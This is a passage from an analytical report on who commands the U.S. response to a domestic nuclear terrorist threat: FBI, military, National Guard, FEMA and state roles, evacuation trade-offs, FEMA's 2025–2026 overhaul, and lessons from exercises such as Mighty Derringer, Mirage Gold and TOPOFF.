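The officer also had different priorities from a detective. His were supposed to be, in order, protecting life, preventing the use of the weapon, limiting the consequences if someone used it, and protecting property. Preserving evidence was not one of them, and although a team could consider evidence when choosing a method, it could not lower its safety standards to preserve it.

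Troops giving technical help normally went unarmed. The Secretary of Defense could authorize weapons in advance if the FBI commander agreed, but even then troops could use force only in self-defense. The FBI was supposed to make the area safe before the troops arrived. Troops could join agents in questioning a suspect only when they needed information about the device to render it safe.

The guidance Brake describes was stricter than the statute. Section 831 already allowed soldiers to make arrests in 2001, but the guidance kept technical teams away from hostile fire and required the President's approval for an assault. The public documents do not show whether this is still the practice.

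According to Brake, in 2001 a military team could render safe suspicious nuclear material or a device that was not yet a weapon, but it needed approval from the National Command Authority (the President and the Secretary of Defense, or their authorized deputies) to do so for a suspected weapon. So if soldiers were handling a suspected weapon, neither the FBI commander nor the officer beside her had the final say. This does not settle who would give the order to FBI bomb technicians.

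Moving the device afterward did not count as technical assistance under either statute, so the military needed separate legal authority and funding to transport it. The FBI had to obtain approval for the disposal, including the final site. A team that had made the device safe might therefore have had to guard it while officials determined who could move it.

### Handing an assault to the military

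The FBI has its own Hostage Rescue Team, a full-time tactical unit. In 2001, the team had 91 authorized positions and had to be able to leave within four hours of notification. The FBI would normally ask for a military assault force only if several incidents overwhelmed its own teams or the target was beyond their abilities.

In the port city, suppose agents see a dozen heavily armed people around the case on Wednesday evening. Under the procedure Brake describes, an assault would pass to the military and back in these steps:

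1. The FBI on-scene commander asks the FBI Director to recommend military help to the Attorney General, who confers with the Secretary of Defense.
2. A special operations task force prepares. Its commander joins the FBI's command group in the JOC so that he can follow events first-hand. With the approval of the Justice Department and the FBI commander, a limited number of troops can wait near the site.
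3. The Attorney General advises the President that the situation calls for military force. If the President agrees, he uses the Insurrection Act.
4. The Secretary of Defense notifies the task force commander, and word reaches the FBI commander through the Attorney General and the FBI. The two commanders arrange the transfer. Control of the tactical operation passes when the FBI commander gives it up and the military commander accepts it.
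5. Until the assault phase begins, the FBI commander can take control back if she decides that she no longer needs the military. The military commander must agree that his troops can withdraw safely.
6. When the incident is over, the military commander returns control of the site to the FBI commander. His troops normally leave, but she can ask key people to stay if the investigation needs them.

The FBI gives up only the tactical operation. The Attorney General, through the FBI, keeps coordinating every agency helping to resolve the incident. While soldiers prepare to enter the yard, FBI agents can still trace the sender's phone and look for a second device across town.

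The procedure is less clear if the FBI commander decides late to stop the assault. Suppose agents learn that the case in the yard is a decoy and that the attackers plan to set off the real device when they hear shooting. If the assault phase has not begun, she can ask for control back, subject to the military commander's judgment about his troops' safety. If it has begun, she no longer can, although the Secretary of Defense could presumably still order the troops to stop. Brake does not define when the assault begins. It could be when the first vehicle moves or when someone breaks through the gate, which might be several minutes later.

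His account is also 25 years old. Classified directives issued since then may have shortened the approvals or defined the handover more precisely.

### The National Guard

The National Guard can serve under a governor or the President. On state active duty, the governor commands it and the state normally pays. Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the governor still commands it but the federal government pays. When the President calls it into federal service under Title 10, its members join the federal military chain of command.

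National Guard members can lose some of their authority when the President calls them into federal service. Under a governor's command, they are outside the Posse Comitatus Act and can help the police if state law allows it. Once they are in federal service, the Act applies to them, and they can help the police only under one of its exceptions. If the President takes control of Guard members at a roadblock, they may therefore lose the authority to stop cars.

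Every state has at least one Guard civil support team for weapons of mass destruction. There are 57 teams nationwide, each with 22 full-time members. They identify hazards, estimate the likely effects, advise the local commander, and help arrange for more support. They usually work for the governor, and they don't take over the scene. In the port city, the state's team might be measuring radiation at the yard before any active-duty unit received orders. The FBI commander could ask for the team's readings but could not order it to another pier.

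If Guard members and federal troops are working in the same disaster, one officer can command both, but only if the President authorizes it and the governor consents (32 USC 325). This dual-status commander serves as both a state and a federal officer, taking orders from the governor for the Guard and orders that come from the President for the federal troops.

The two forces remain legally separate. If the governor wants troops to keep people out of a contaminated district, the dual-status commander can use state Guard members to enforce the closure. The commander can have federal soldiers deliver food nearby, but can't send them to arrest trespassers simply because the Guard is short of people.

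Putting one officer in command of both state and federal forces makes it less likely that two convoys will head for the same bridge, but it doesn't resolve disputes between the governor and the President. If the governor wants every helicopter to evacuate hospitals and the President wants the federal ones to support the FBI, the officer must follow the governor's orders for the state helicopters and the President's orders for the federal ones. The officer has no authority over the FBI or the Energy Department's scientists.

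### When the weapon is American

The military has a much larger role when there is an accident with an American nuclear weapon in Defense Department custody. The department then leads the response and can take control of the land around the weapon.

If a military transport crashed on a farm, FEMA's annex would allow the senior Defense Department representative to declare a National Defense Area around the wreckage. Such an area temporarily places non-federal land under the department's effective control to protect secrets or equipment. The representative would set the boundary, mark it with a physical barrier and put up warning signs. The department would try to get the farmer's consent, but military necessity would determine the area's location, size and shape.

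The Energy Department's equivalent is the National Security Area, which is based on the Atomic Energy Act. In either area, the department with custody manages the response inside the boundary and works with state and local officials on public safety outside it. If wind carries radioactive dust across the boundary toward a nearby school, for example, the officer inside the area needs the county's help to protect the children.

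If someone steals the weapon, the FBI and FEMA probably take over the lead from the custodian. FEMA's definition of a nuclear device supports that reading, because it includes an American weapon outside its custodian's control.

FEMA's description of NEST suggests the opposite. It refers to weapons "in DOD and DOE custody, including a lost or stolen weapon", which, read literally, means that a stolen weapon is still in custody. "Custody" may mean legal responsibility here, or the phrase may only be intended to show that NEST helps with stolen weapons as well as damaged ones. The passage describes what the team can do, so it is weak evidence about who leads.

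The Department of Defense's *Inter-DoD Functional Annex*, which follows an older response framework, assigns coordination by type of incident. The department coordinates the response to accidents with weapons in its custody, while the FBI coordinates the law-enforcement response to terrorism. This fits the idea that the FBI would lead after a theft, but the annex does not cover what happens when the military gets the weapon back.

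Suppose thieves take a weapon from an Air Force convoy and abandon their truck on the same farm, where an Air Force patrol finds it an hour later. The FBI has to preserve the crime scene, including fingerprints on the truck and perhaps on the weapon, while the Air Force has to protect the weapon's design. If the patrol has legally regained custody of the weapon, the senior Defense Department official can probably declare a National Defense Area, but that would put the FBI's evidence inside a military boundary. If the weapon is legally still missing until an official transfer, that power is less certain.

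Soldiers guarding the weapon would probably be acting for a military purpose, which the Posse Comitatus Act permits. Chasing the thieves into a neighboring town to arrest them looks more like police work, so section 831(f) would be the safer legal basis. The sensible arrangement is for the Air Force to control access to the weapon and the FBI to control the investigation, with cleared FBI agents working inside the boundary. But the public texts do not require that division, and the two officials at the farm might have to negotiate it.

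### The case for a larger military lead

Brake describes a debate over whether the military should lead the response to some domestic attacks. One argument for a military lead is speed, since technical help and an assault fall under different rules, and officials may have to satisfy several of them as a deadline approaches. Many of the experts Brake cites wanted Congress to settle the military's authority in advance. Congress partly addressed the problem in 2011 by extending section 282 to every kind of weapon of mass destruction, but it left the separate approvals for an assault in the Insurrection Act.

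Supporters of a larger military role also argue that the armed forces could provide more people and equipment. If terrorists had devices in two cities, the FBI might have to divide its Hostage Rescue Team and its small group of technical specialists. Brake thought the military appeared able to stop a planned attack or respond to one in progress when the FBI lacked the capability.

Opponents worry about what else a President could do with that power. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* links the Act to constitutional safeguards that grew out of the British army's abuses of American colonists. If a law let generals lead whenever officials suspected a nuclear threat, a hoax might bring soldiers into homes. Much of the evidence would be secret, so the public might not be able to judge whether the emergency had been real.

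Some defense officials had the more practical objection that domestic crisis work would distract troops from preparing for war. Others doubted that soldiers had the right training for police work, although Brake notes that the relevant forces practiced such operations with federal agencies.

Putting the military in charge could also complicate the trial. Suppose a soldier searching the storage yard finds a phone that identifies the bomb maker. The defense will want to know where he found it, who handled it and whether the search was lawful. The soldier may have to testify, though his unit wants to protect his identity and tactics. In 2001, the FBI promised to protect both as far as the law allowed, but the law also gives a defendant the right to challenge the evidence against him.

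The argument about speed is strong, but it mainly supports faster approvals. Congress could speed up approval of an assault without putting a general in charge of interviews and warrants. The argument about capacity is strongest for the assault and for work on the device, and the military can already do both with the right approval. The capacity argument is much weaker while nobody knows where the device is, because a larger tactical force doesn't help with investigative work such as reading a suspect's bank records.

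Supporters of the FBI's lead also have limited evidence. Brake reports that most accounts described the bureau's relationship with military crisis forces as clear, and that exercises had gone well. But the official review of the large exercise he cites had not been published when he wrote, and participants in a planned exercise can arrange legal advice in advance. A harder case is two devices on the same night, with the FBI's best team already committed to one city. Even people who want the FBI to keep the investigation might reasonably want a military commander ready to take over the assault at the second site.

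## FEMA, the states and the decision to warn the public

Agents, scientists and soldiers may be working on the device in the port city before anyone has decided whether the people living near it should leave. State and local governments normally make that decision, but the FBI has most of the information they need. FEMA leads the federal response to the effects of any intentional incident. It can offer these governments advice and transport, but it can't give them orders.

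Before a detonation there are no casualties to care for, so FEMA's lead role is mostly to plan, advise and get people ready, while the FBI leads the investigation and the search. The two jobs conflict because the large, early preparations that would save the most lives are also the easiest for the sender to notice.

### Where FEMA and the FBI meet

In Washington, the FBI and FEMA work together in the Consequence Management Coordination Unit (CMCU), which FEMA staffs and manages inside the FBI's WMDSG. After the FBI notifies FEMA of a credible threat and activates the WMDSG, FEMA sends staff to the unit. NNSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services provide technical support. FEMA describes the unit as the WMDSG's principal adviser on consequence management. Its staff work out who would be at risk, suggest preparations that could reduce harm, help position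 responders, and recommend whether people should shelter or evacuate.

The unit is useful because its staff can follow the investigation as it develops. They can, for example, suggest evacuation routes that avoid streets where agents are secretly watching a suspect.

In the port city, the consequence management group in the JOC does similar work for the FBI on-scene commander. Because the group includes state and local officials, it may be the governor's best source of information before a detonation.

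After a detonation, senior federal and state officials would meet mainly in the Unified Coordination Group (UCG), which sometimes also includes people from local governments and private companies. FEMA calls it a decision-making body and expects every member to have significant authority over some part of the incident. Its members include the State Coordinating Officer and the Federal Coordinating Officer, whom FEMA designates to coordinate federal help once the President has declared a disaster or emergency. They work from a Joint Field Office near the affected area, and their staff supply the responders at the scene but do not direct them.

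A state therefore has a stronger formal position after an attack than before one. Its representative in the UCG helps make decisions, while its representative in the JOC can influence the FBI commander's decisions but can't share the commander's authority over the law-enforcement response.

FEMA's description of the UCG includes no way to break a tie, so members who disagreed would presumably have to compromise or call their superiors.

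### Declaring an emergency

The Stafford Act lets the President declare a "major disaster" or an "emergency". Normally a governor, or the chief executive of a federally recognized tribe, asks for the declaration because the state or tribe can't handle the incident alone. Once the President approves it, FEMA can assign tasks to other federal agencies and pay for eligible work from the Disaster Relief Fund. The federal government usually pays 75 percent of the cost of direct help and the state pays the rest, though the President can waive the state's share.

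A governor can get some kinds of federal help faster than others. If he needs direct help, such as generators, he can request an emergency declaration by phone. If he wants money for individuals or reimbursement for the state's costs, officials normally make a preliminary damage assessment first. On Wednesday the port city has no damage to assess, so an emergency declaration for direct help is the more promising request.

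The President can also act without a governor's request if the incident is primarily a federal responsibility. A terrorist nuclear threat probably qualifies, because the federal government has primary authority over preventing terrorism. A governor who did not want federal help could still argue that the states have primary authority over the consequences. Few governors would refuse help, so the power matters more when a governor can't ask, for example because the attack has destroyed the state capital's communications.

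After a declaration, FEMA can send a state help needed to save lives and prevent suffering without waiting for the state to request each item. Congress gave FEMA this power in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The governor still keeps the powers of that office, even if the state did not request the declaration. FEMA could send 200 buses to the port city, but state or local officials would decide whether to tell people to board them.

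A declaration would also make it hard to keep a search secret. If the President declared an emergency in one port city where there was no storm or fire, the sender would probably guess why. Without a declaration, federal agencies could begin work quietly under their own legal powers, but they would have to pay for it from their existing budgets or find another agency able to reimburse them.

### The governor wants to evacuate

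It is 2 p.m. on Wednesday, 16 hours before the deadline. The governor's emergency manager tells him it would take 12 hours to clear the districts nearest the harbor, so he has until 6 p.m. to decide. The FBI has not yet matched the photograph to the storage yard. The on-scene commander thinks someone is watching the harbor for the sender, and she asks the governor to wait.

The disagreement is about whether an evacuation would raise the chance of a detonation enough to outweigh the lives it would save. Suppose an evacuation would get half the people out before the device went off. On average, it would save lives unless it at least doubled the chance of a detonation. If that chance is 10 percent while the search stays quiet, evacuating is better as long as alarming the sender would raise it to less than 20 percent.

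Nobody could know these numbers with any confidence. The commander knows more about how the sender might react, and the governor's staff know more about how fast the city can evacuate. The sender might also set off the device in the first hour of an evacuation, when most people would still be in the city and many would be in cars, which shield against radiation less well than large buildings do. Or he might take it to another city that has had no warning.

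The commander can't forbid the evacuation, because the annex leaves that decision to state and local governments. FEMA's planners evidently expected disagreements, because they want to collect information during an incident, including any conflicts between federal recommendations and other governments' orders.

| Official | What the official can do | What the official can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
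| Governor | Order an evacuation under state law, or decide against one | Make the FBI disclose everything it knows |
| Mayor | Usually order a local evacuation | Necessarily prevail over the governor, since that depends on state law |
| FBI on-scene commander | Ask for a delay, explain the risk and control the crime scene | Cancel or order a citywide evacuation |
| FEMA Administrator | Recommend a course of action and send help | Decide for the state |
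| Attorney General | Control what federal agencies disclose and appeal to the governor directly | Use the annex to give a governor orders |
| President | Direct the federal agencies and call the National Guard into federal service | Use the annex to cancel the governor's order |

The President has more leverage over the governor than any other federal official. For example, he could call the state's National Guard into federal service, which could leave the governor without the people needed to direct traffic. But that would be a drastic way to delay an evacuation, and the sender of the threat might notice it too.

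In this case, a governor determined to warn the public can do so. The FBI can influence him mainly through what it chooses to share. He has seen the email because the sender wrote to his office, but he may not know what agents have learned since.

This could make the disagreement worse. If the commander expects the governor to order an evacuation no matter what she tells him, she has reason to tell him less. The governor has reason to ignore her advice if he suspects she is showing him only the evidence for waiting. They would be better off if they had agreed long before Wednesday on what the FBI would share in a case like this.

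The governor also has options between a full evacuation and doing nothing. In the early hours after a detonation, FEMA expects to tell survivors to shelter first and evacuate later. The governor could have shelter instructions written, translated and ready to broadcast by 6 p.m. without anyone outside his office noticing. The instructions could reduce radiation exposure among people farther from the device, but they would not protect those closest to it.

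### Who can speak to the public

Federal agencies must clear public statements with the Attorney General. During a credible threat, they must also closely coordinate their contacts with state and local governments, so a FEMA regional official who wanted to warn a mayor privately might need to check with Washington first.

The clearance rules are less clear for a governor, because one passage of the annex does not specify whose information it covers. The annex creates no new legal authority, so that passage alone can't stop a governor from calling a press conference and reading out the email. If the FBI had given him classified information, he would have to consider the separate laws that protect it.

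It would also be risky for the governor to speak alone. If the governor told residents to leave at 5 p.m. and reporters called FEMA to ask which roads were safe, FEMA staff might have a good answer but no clearance to give it. Some residents would take FEMA's silence to mean that the governor was exaggerating, and others would assume that things were worse than he had said.

In the 1990s, FEMA and the FBI planned to run separate press centers, with the FBI answering questions about the threat and the investigation and FEMA answering questions about relief. This suited the agencies better than the public, since a person deciding whether to collect a child from school needs to know about both. The Homeland Security public affairs office now maintains a common federal communications strategy. This should make contradictory statements less likely, but several senior offices may still have to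 agree on the wording.

Delay would do the most harm just after a detonation, when people need to hear within minutes that they should stay indoors. FEMA can alert every cell phone in an area that quickly. The safest approach would be for federal officials to approve the basic shelter message in advance, so that only details such as the location have to be added on the day.

### Preparing without alerting the sender

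Moving doctors, buses and medicine toward the city is almost as sensitive as warning the public. The 2023 annex makes the CMCU responsible for getting responders into position, but it does not explain how the unit should do this or who approves each move. It also does not address positioning resources ahead of an imminent terrorist threat.

FEMA's 1997 annex was more specific. If consequences became imminent, FEMA was to consult the White House and the governor's office immediately on whether to use the Stafford Act to send people and equipment in advance. It was also to notify and coordinate with the FBI. The unpublished prevention plan may contain a modern version of this procedure, but a state official who had read only the annex would not know whether it does.

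Glick, a former Justice Department lawyer who advised the FBI on setting up the WMDSG, has written two articles about the problem. In the first, he notes that a terrorist who sees relief workers gathering can change tactics or attack somewhere else, while a hurricane arrives whether or not the government has prepared for it. Glick argues that the WMDSG, with FEMA's unit inside it, made it possible in practice to plan for both jobs together, and he urges state and local governments to train with it. He helped shape the group and was working for a company that runs preparedness exercises when he wrote the article, so his praise is not independent evidence that the group works well.

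His second article, HSToday's *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations*, is more critical of existing plans. Glick notes that national guidance told planners to coordinate relief and law enforcement but did not explain how to do this before an attack the public knew nothing about. He proposes dividing every possible preparation into four phases:

- **Alert or activation:** telling people that officials may need them.
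- **Staging:** assembling and loading people and equipment.
- **Deployment:** moving them to or near the possible site.
- **Employment:** putting them to work.

Planners from both sides would then rate how likely each phase of each preparation was to alert the attacker, choosing from "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely". For the port city, their ratings might look like this:

| Preparation | Alert | Staging | Deployment | Employment |
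| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra surgeons for city hospitals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Medicine for radiation injuries | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely |
| Buses for an evacuation | Unlikely | Likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |

These ratings are made up, but they show how the method could change the argument between the governor and the FBI commander. The two could agree to put medicine in a warehouse across town, ask surgeons to stay near their phones, and hold the buses in another county, rather than argue only about whether to evacuate. These steps would save the city several hours if the FBI didn't find the device, and few people would ever know about them if it did.

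Glick lists seven planning steps. Officials would form a team from relief and law enforcement, make sure everyone understood the difficulties, and list the possible preparations. They would divide these into phases, rate them, write a joint plan, and then keep practicing and revising it.

The plan would have to account for preparations that depend on one another, since medicine in a warehouse is of little use without people to hand it out. It would also have to consider their combined effect, because the sender would be more likely to notice 20 trucks, a field hospital and a row of empty buses on the same afternoon than one unfamiliar truck. The ratings could change during the threat. If a local television station reported the email at 4 p.m., there would be much less reason to keep the buses out of sight.

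One weakness of the proposal is that its ratings are guesses about what a stranger will notice, and a sender who worked at the hospital would notice different things from one watching the harbor from a hotel. It also does not determine who makes the final decision. Glick accepts that officials may sometimes have to go ahead with a preparation that could alert the attacker, and he leaves that judgment to senior leaders. In the port city, the proposal would help the governor and the commander understand their options better, but they could still disagree.

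State officials would ideally take part from the start. Glick recommends that states put their own police and emergency managers in one place, as the federal government does with the CMCU. This seems sensible, because state or local governments would handle many of the most visible preparations, such as opening shelters.

### FEMA since 2025

All of this assumes that FEMA has the staff and political support to do its part. In January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump suggested getting rid of the agency. He then appointed a 12-member FEMA Review Council to recommend changes, according to The Independent's *Trump proposed getting rid of FEMA*. By August, before the council had reported, the administration had reduced FEMA's workforce and cut programs intended to limit damage from future disasters.

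In November 2025, three people familiar with a draft of the council's report said that the office of Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had cut it from more than 160 pages to about 20, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration makes major changes to a report it commissioned*. A later draft proposed halving FEMA's workforce over two to three years and keeping the agency within Homeland Security, according to CNN's *Trump’s FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025).

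The council's final report, released in May 2026, called for a smaller, "transformed agency" and more responsibility for the states, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026). It did not recommend abolishing the agency's work. Disasters would qualify for federal support by meeting measurable criteria fixed in advance, and states would receive direct payments within 30 days instead of waiting for reimbursement. Many of the changes would need legislation.

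The administration seems to have dropped the idea of closing FEMA. David Richardson, who led the agency in 2025 and worked to eliminate it, now says as much in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026). This is one former official's account, but it fits the council's decision not to recommend abolishing the agency.

FEMA therefore still formally has the lead role in an intentional nuclear incident. Staff cuts would probably affect the CMCU less than they would affect relief work after a detonation, since the unit needs fairly few specialists, while relief for a damaged city could require thousands of people for months. Losing even a few of those specialists could still weaken the unit, because they have to understand radiation, disaster relief and the FBI's methods.

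In FEMA's announcement of the council's report, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, called the agency's readiness "stronger than ever". According to the same announcement, the Department of Homeland Security had gone without funding for a total of more than 100 days. The announcement included no staffing figures or exercise results that would let a governor judge Mullin's claim.

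The proposed rules for federal aid could matter more in a small radiological attack than in a nuclear detonation. A detonation in a city would meet almost any threshold for aid, but a dispersal device that contaminated four blocks and injured few people might not, depending on what Congress and FEMA chose to measure. A threat that had not yet caused damage would be even less likely to qualify, unless the rules made an exception or the President acted without a request.

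States might also be less prepared for the first hours. Sommer and Hersher (2026) reported in *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* that the council recommended a higher bar for federal help and less federal money for state preparedness. State and local governments would still have to plan evacuation routes, open shelters and decide when to tell people to move. A wealthy state with a large emergency agency might manage this, but a poorer one might not have enough drivers to evacuate a city, even with the authority to order it.

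Governors may also have become less sure of getting federal money. An Associated Press analysis found that Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states, according to Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). The analysis covered disaster aid in general, so it is weak evidence of how a president would respond to a nuclear threat. The delays and denials could still influence a governor deciding at 6 p.m. on Wednesday whether to evacuate, because the state may have to pay for the whole operation if the email turns out to be a hoax.

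### The Homeland Security weapons office

The Department of Homeland Security has also had a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. According to Glick, Congress established it in law to give the department a focal point for countering these weapons. In 2023, FEMA said the office supported a worldwide network for detecting nuclear and radioactive material. The office also helped federal, state and local partners with equipment, research, training and exercises, and kept a continuous watch in the department's operations center.

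FEMA's description of the office dates from May 2023, and the office may no longer exist in that form or have those jobs. A governor or police chief relying on the description would need to confirm who now provides the equipment and training.

The annex did not give the office the lead for any type of incident, so closing or shrinking the office would not change who was in charge in the port city. Police who had working radiation detectors and had practiced with them could begin checking the docks on Tuesday morning, while federal teams were still on their way. If the office closed or shrank and nobody took over its support for the police, the FBI and the Energy Department would have to do more of the early searching themselves.

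## Where divided command has broken down in exercises and reviews

Federal agencies have rehearsed threats like the one to the port city since the 1970s. Participants have often disagreed about who was in charge. In the best-documented exercise, they had to settle the question among themselves because no written rule settled it.

### Mighty Derringer and the question of who takes over

That exercise was Mighty Derringer, which the National Security Council sponsored in December 1986. *Exercise Mighty Derringer*, a State Department memo (Borg, 1986), lists its locations as Indianapolis, Washington and the Nevada Test Site, which stood in for a foreign country. In the scenario, terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices and hidden one abroad and one in the United States. Investigators traced the second to Indianapolis, where NEST found it in a house (Smale, 1987, *Trip Report December 7 to 13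 Camp Atterbury Indianapolis Indiana*).

In the Indianapolis exercise, the FBI was supposed to lead until the device went off or was no longer a danger. Its Hostage Rescue Team negotiated with the terrorists and then staged a full-scale assault, and specialists simulated disabling the device. The controllers then continued as though the specialists had failed, because they also wanted to practice the aftermath. In FEMA's *Report on Montrev/Indianapolis Terrorist Situation No 3* (1986), a simulated one-kiloton explosion at 7 a.m. on December 11 had flattened 20 square blocks, and Indiana's governor had asked the President to declare a major disaster.

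The National Security Council then told players in the field that the leadership was changing, which they had not expected. More than 400 players and controllers took part in the Indianapolis half of the exercise, and by most accounts they coped well. Chambers (1986), the controller for that site, wrote in *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS* that the transition went smoothly, perhaps due "more to good will than good policy and procedure."

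Officials in Washington had more trouble. Two hours after the imaginary explosion, they met at FBI headquarters, partly to make up for how little the bureau's Washington staff had taken part in the exercise. Nelson (1986), in *Mighty Derringer Meeting at FBI Headquarters*, recorded that everyone wanted somebody in charge of the federal response but disagreed about who it should be.

In the group's view, each candidate to lead the response lacked either the authority or the preparation to manage all of it. The FBI had the authority to lead a terrorist case before a detonation but not afterward. The Energy Department could spend money on the problem at either stage, but it was not prepared to run the full range of disaster relief. FEMA could coordinate other agencies but could direct them only if the President declared a disaster or the White House made a senior FEMA official its representative.

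The declaration would have given FEMA both money and the power to direct. But FEMA had recommended against one during the exercise because the disaster law of the time covered only 75 percent of the costs. It wanted Congress to pass a special appropriation instead, which would have left FEMA without the power to lead. Its representatives at the meeting were willing to coordinate but, in Nelson's words, "not eager to be in charge," and they seemed to prefer that the Energy Department lead.

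The group proposed that a White House appointee, perhaps of cabinet rank, take charge at the scene. The President would have to choose this person before a detonation, so that he or she could start work as soon as it happened. The EPA would take over much later, when most of the remaining work was long-term recovery. Nelson wanted a working group under the National Security Council to write all this down soon, while people still remembered the arguments.

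PDD-39 later adopted part of the idea by providing for a personal representative of the President. FEMA's public abstract of the directive, reprinted in a staff statement in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), adds that the government would keep a roster of senior and former officials trained to serve at short notice. But the representative would serve only during the recovery, whereas the officials in 1986 had wanted someone ready earlier, while the FBI was still leading.

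### Who commands beside the device

A second dispute in Mighty Derringer was over command at the working point, the few yards around the device. Ray Duncan described it in a critique that a Los Alamos manager circulated with Henry (1987), in *Comments on Mighty Derringer*. Everyone seemed to agree that the FBI or the military was in command from the assault until the area was secure. Scientists and military bomb technicians would then both move in, but the Defense and Energy Departments had no formal joint policy on which of them was in command.

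Duncan thought only one person could command at the working point and that it should be the Energy Department's on-scene commander. He worried that two highly technical organizations might each give a complicated recommendation to an FBI official who was not equipped to choose between them. He noted some sensitivity about placing military personnel under a civilian but thought the agencies could manage it if the civilian respected the bomb technicians' own command structure.

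In the exercise, the senior officials at both sites resolved the problem themselves. Duncan took this as a sign that reasonable people can generally reach reasonable solutions in a crisis, but he did not want to rely on it. He recommended a formal policy among the Energy, Defense and State Departments and the FBI to set out who commanded during each phase and how to move from one phase to the next. Chambers likewise found that the agencies needed clearer joint procedures for withdrawing the Hostage Rescue Team, securing the perimeter and clearing a path to the device.

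The overseas half of the exercise came closer to disaster. NEST's members fitted well into the American embassy's part of the interagency emergency support team, but another part of the team acted on its own and nearly caused the device to detonate, according to Strickfaden's *Mighty Derringer Comments*. He concluded that the people involved did not understand what a nuclear explosion would do. The State Department led abroad, so this was not a failure of FBI leadership, but it is still the clearest case in the Mighty Derringer papers of a team nearly causing a simulated catastrophe by acting without the others.

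The change between phases also led to an odd decision in Indianapolis. Soon after the simulated detonation, planners prepared to send NEST's search teams home because there was nothing left to search for. But the city urgently needed people to measure radiation, and Duncan understood that the searchers could have learned to do it with a little extra training. The planners were still thinking about the search, and whoever was responsible for the next phase had not yet asked for the teams.

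### Mirage Gold and an exercise that its own sponsor doubted

In October 1994, NEST, the FBI, FEMA and the military took part in Mirage Gold, a New Orleans exercise involving a fictional terrorist group called the Patriots of National Unity. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* reported that scientists walked through the French Quarter with radiation detectors hidden in briefcases and, after three days, found a mock weapon on a nearby naval base. Under the policy at the time, the FBI led and NEST supported it.

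The Energy Department's after-action report was favorable. But in a January 1995 memo, Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior department official directly responsible for NEST, questioned the integrity and credibility of the exercise and NEST's leadership (Richelson, 2009, *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*). Beers asked for a full review. That July, a team under Duane Sewell, a former Livermore weapons laboratory official, reported on a long list of subjects, including who had the authority to order and command a deployment and how other agencies took part.

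The department seems to have acted on the criticism. The National Security Archive notes that NEST's exercises later in the 1990s reflected changes made after Mirage Gold.

Mirage Gold is weaker evidence about divided command than Mighty Derringer, because Beers's doubts were about NEST and whether the exercise was run honestly. His doubts do show that a favorable after-action report may prove little. The people who run an exercise usually want it to go well, and in this case the official above them did not trust the result.

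### What the auditors found

In September 1997, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), published *Combating Terrorism*, a survey of federal work against terrorism. GAO counted more than 40 agencies, bureaus and offices with some role. It described the lead-agency arrangement and made no recommendations, but noted that the interagency team for incidents abroad had trained and operated for 11 years, while the DEST, its domestic counterpart, was only starting to organize and train.

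The second review, which GAO published in May 1999, was much more critical. The FBI had drafted two documents on the response to domestic terrorism, a set of guidelines and the plan that the government published in 2001. More than three years after Clinton's directive, the other agencies had approved neither. The FBI had consulted five of them but had left out several others, including the NRC and the Treasury Department, which then included the Secret Service. FBI officials told GAO that they would consult the rest once the first five had agreed.

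GAO also found disputes between police agencies. The FBI and the Secret Service had not always coordinated their command arrangements for major events, though their directors signed an agreement in October 1998. The FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) could both claim jurisdiction over a bombing if nobody knew who had done it, which could well be the case in the first hours after a dirty bomb. ATF moved to the Justice Department in 2003, so the Attorney General can now settle such a dispute.

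GAO was also unclear on whether federal, state or local officials were in charge at the scene of a terrorist crisis, though it was clearer about who was in charge of recovery. The FBI had begun working on this question with state and local governments.

The auditors found that federal agencies held 201 counterterrorism exercises between June 1995 and June 1998, 96 of which involved at least three departments or independent agencies. The sponsoring agency usually concentrated on its own job, so some of the more complicated transfers of command never came up. The FBI's field exercises trained its tactical teams well but generally left out its role as leader of the other agencies. In those three years, the FBI did not take part in any field exercise in which agents dealt with a crisis while others dealt with the consequences of a major attack.

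FEMA had held only tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario. Its staff said they lacked the money for field exercises and did not want to practice procedures that might change, since the FBI's guidelines were still in draft. This was reasonable for FEMA, but it meant the agencies would have to agree on the arrangements before testing them, with little evidence of whether they would work.

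GAO put its recommendations in a classified version of the report, so the public can judge how agencies responded only by their later actions. The agencies finished the interagency plan five and a half years after the directive, and the Treasury and the NRC did not sign it.

In September 2001, shortly after the 9/11 attacks, GAO recommended that the President put one White House office in charge of leading and coordinating the whole effort against terrorism. President Bush created an Office of Homeland Security the next month, and a year later Congress put much of the idea into practice by creating the Department of Homeland Security. These steps largely met the recommendation, which concerned strategy, budgets and programs. A White House coordinator who can tell two departments to stop buying the same equipment doesn't necessarily have command over anyone at the scene of an incident.

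A later GAO review, published in 2013, surveyed emergency managers in 27 major cities, where local officials would be in command during the first hours after an attack. Fewer than half of the cities had finished a specific plan for a dirty bomb, and fewer still had one for an improvised nuclear device. GAO recommended that FEMA tell cities what they would need to be able to do soon after a dirty-bomb attack. FEMA disagreed, though in 2017 the Department of Homeland Security published guidance on the first 100 minutes of such a response that covers much of what GAO had recommended. A city without a plan makes the federal problem of divided command worse, because the FBI and FEMA would have no settled local command to join when they arrived.

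### TOPOFF and two sets of radiation maps

TOPOFF 2, a May 2003 exercise named for the "top officials" who took part, was the first big test of the structure Bush set up. It simulated a dirty bomb attack in Seattle and an outbreak of plague in Chicago. In Seattle, city officials ran the scene and the FBI ran the investigation, while the new Department of Homeland Security sent a Principal Federal Official, who was to represent the Secretary and coordinate the federal response.

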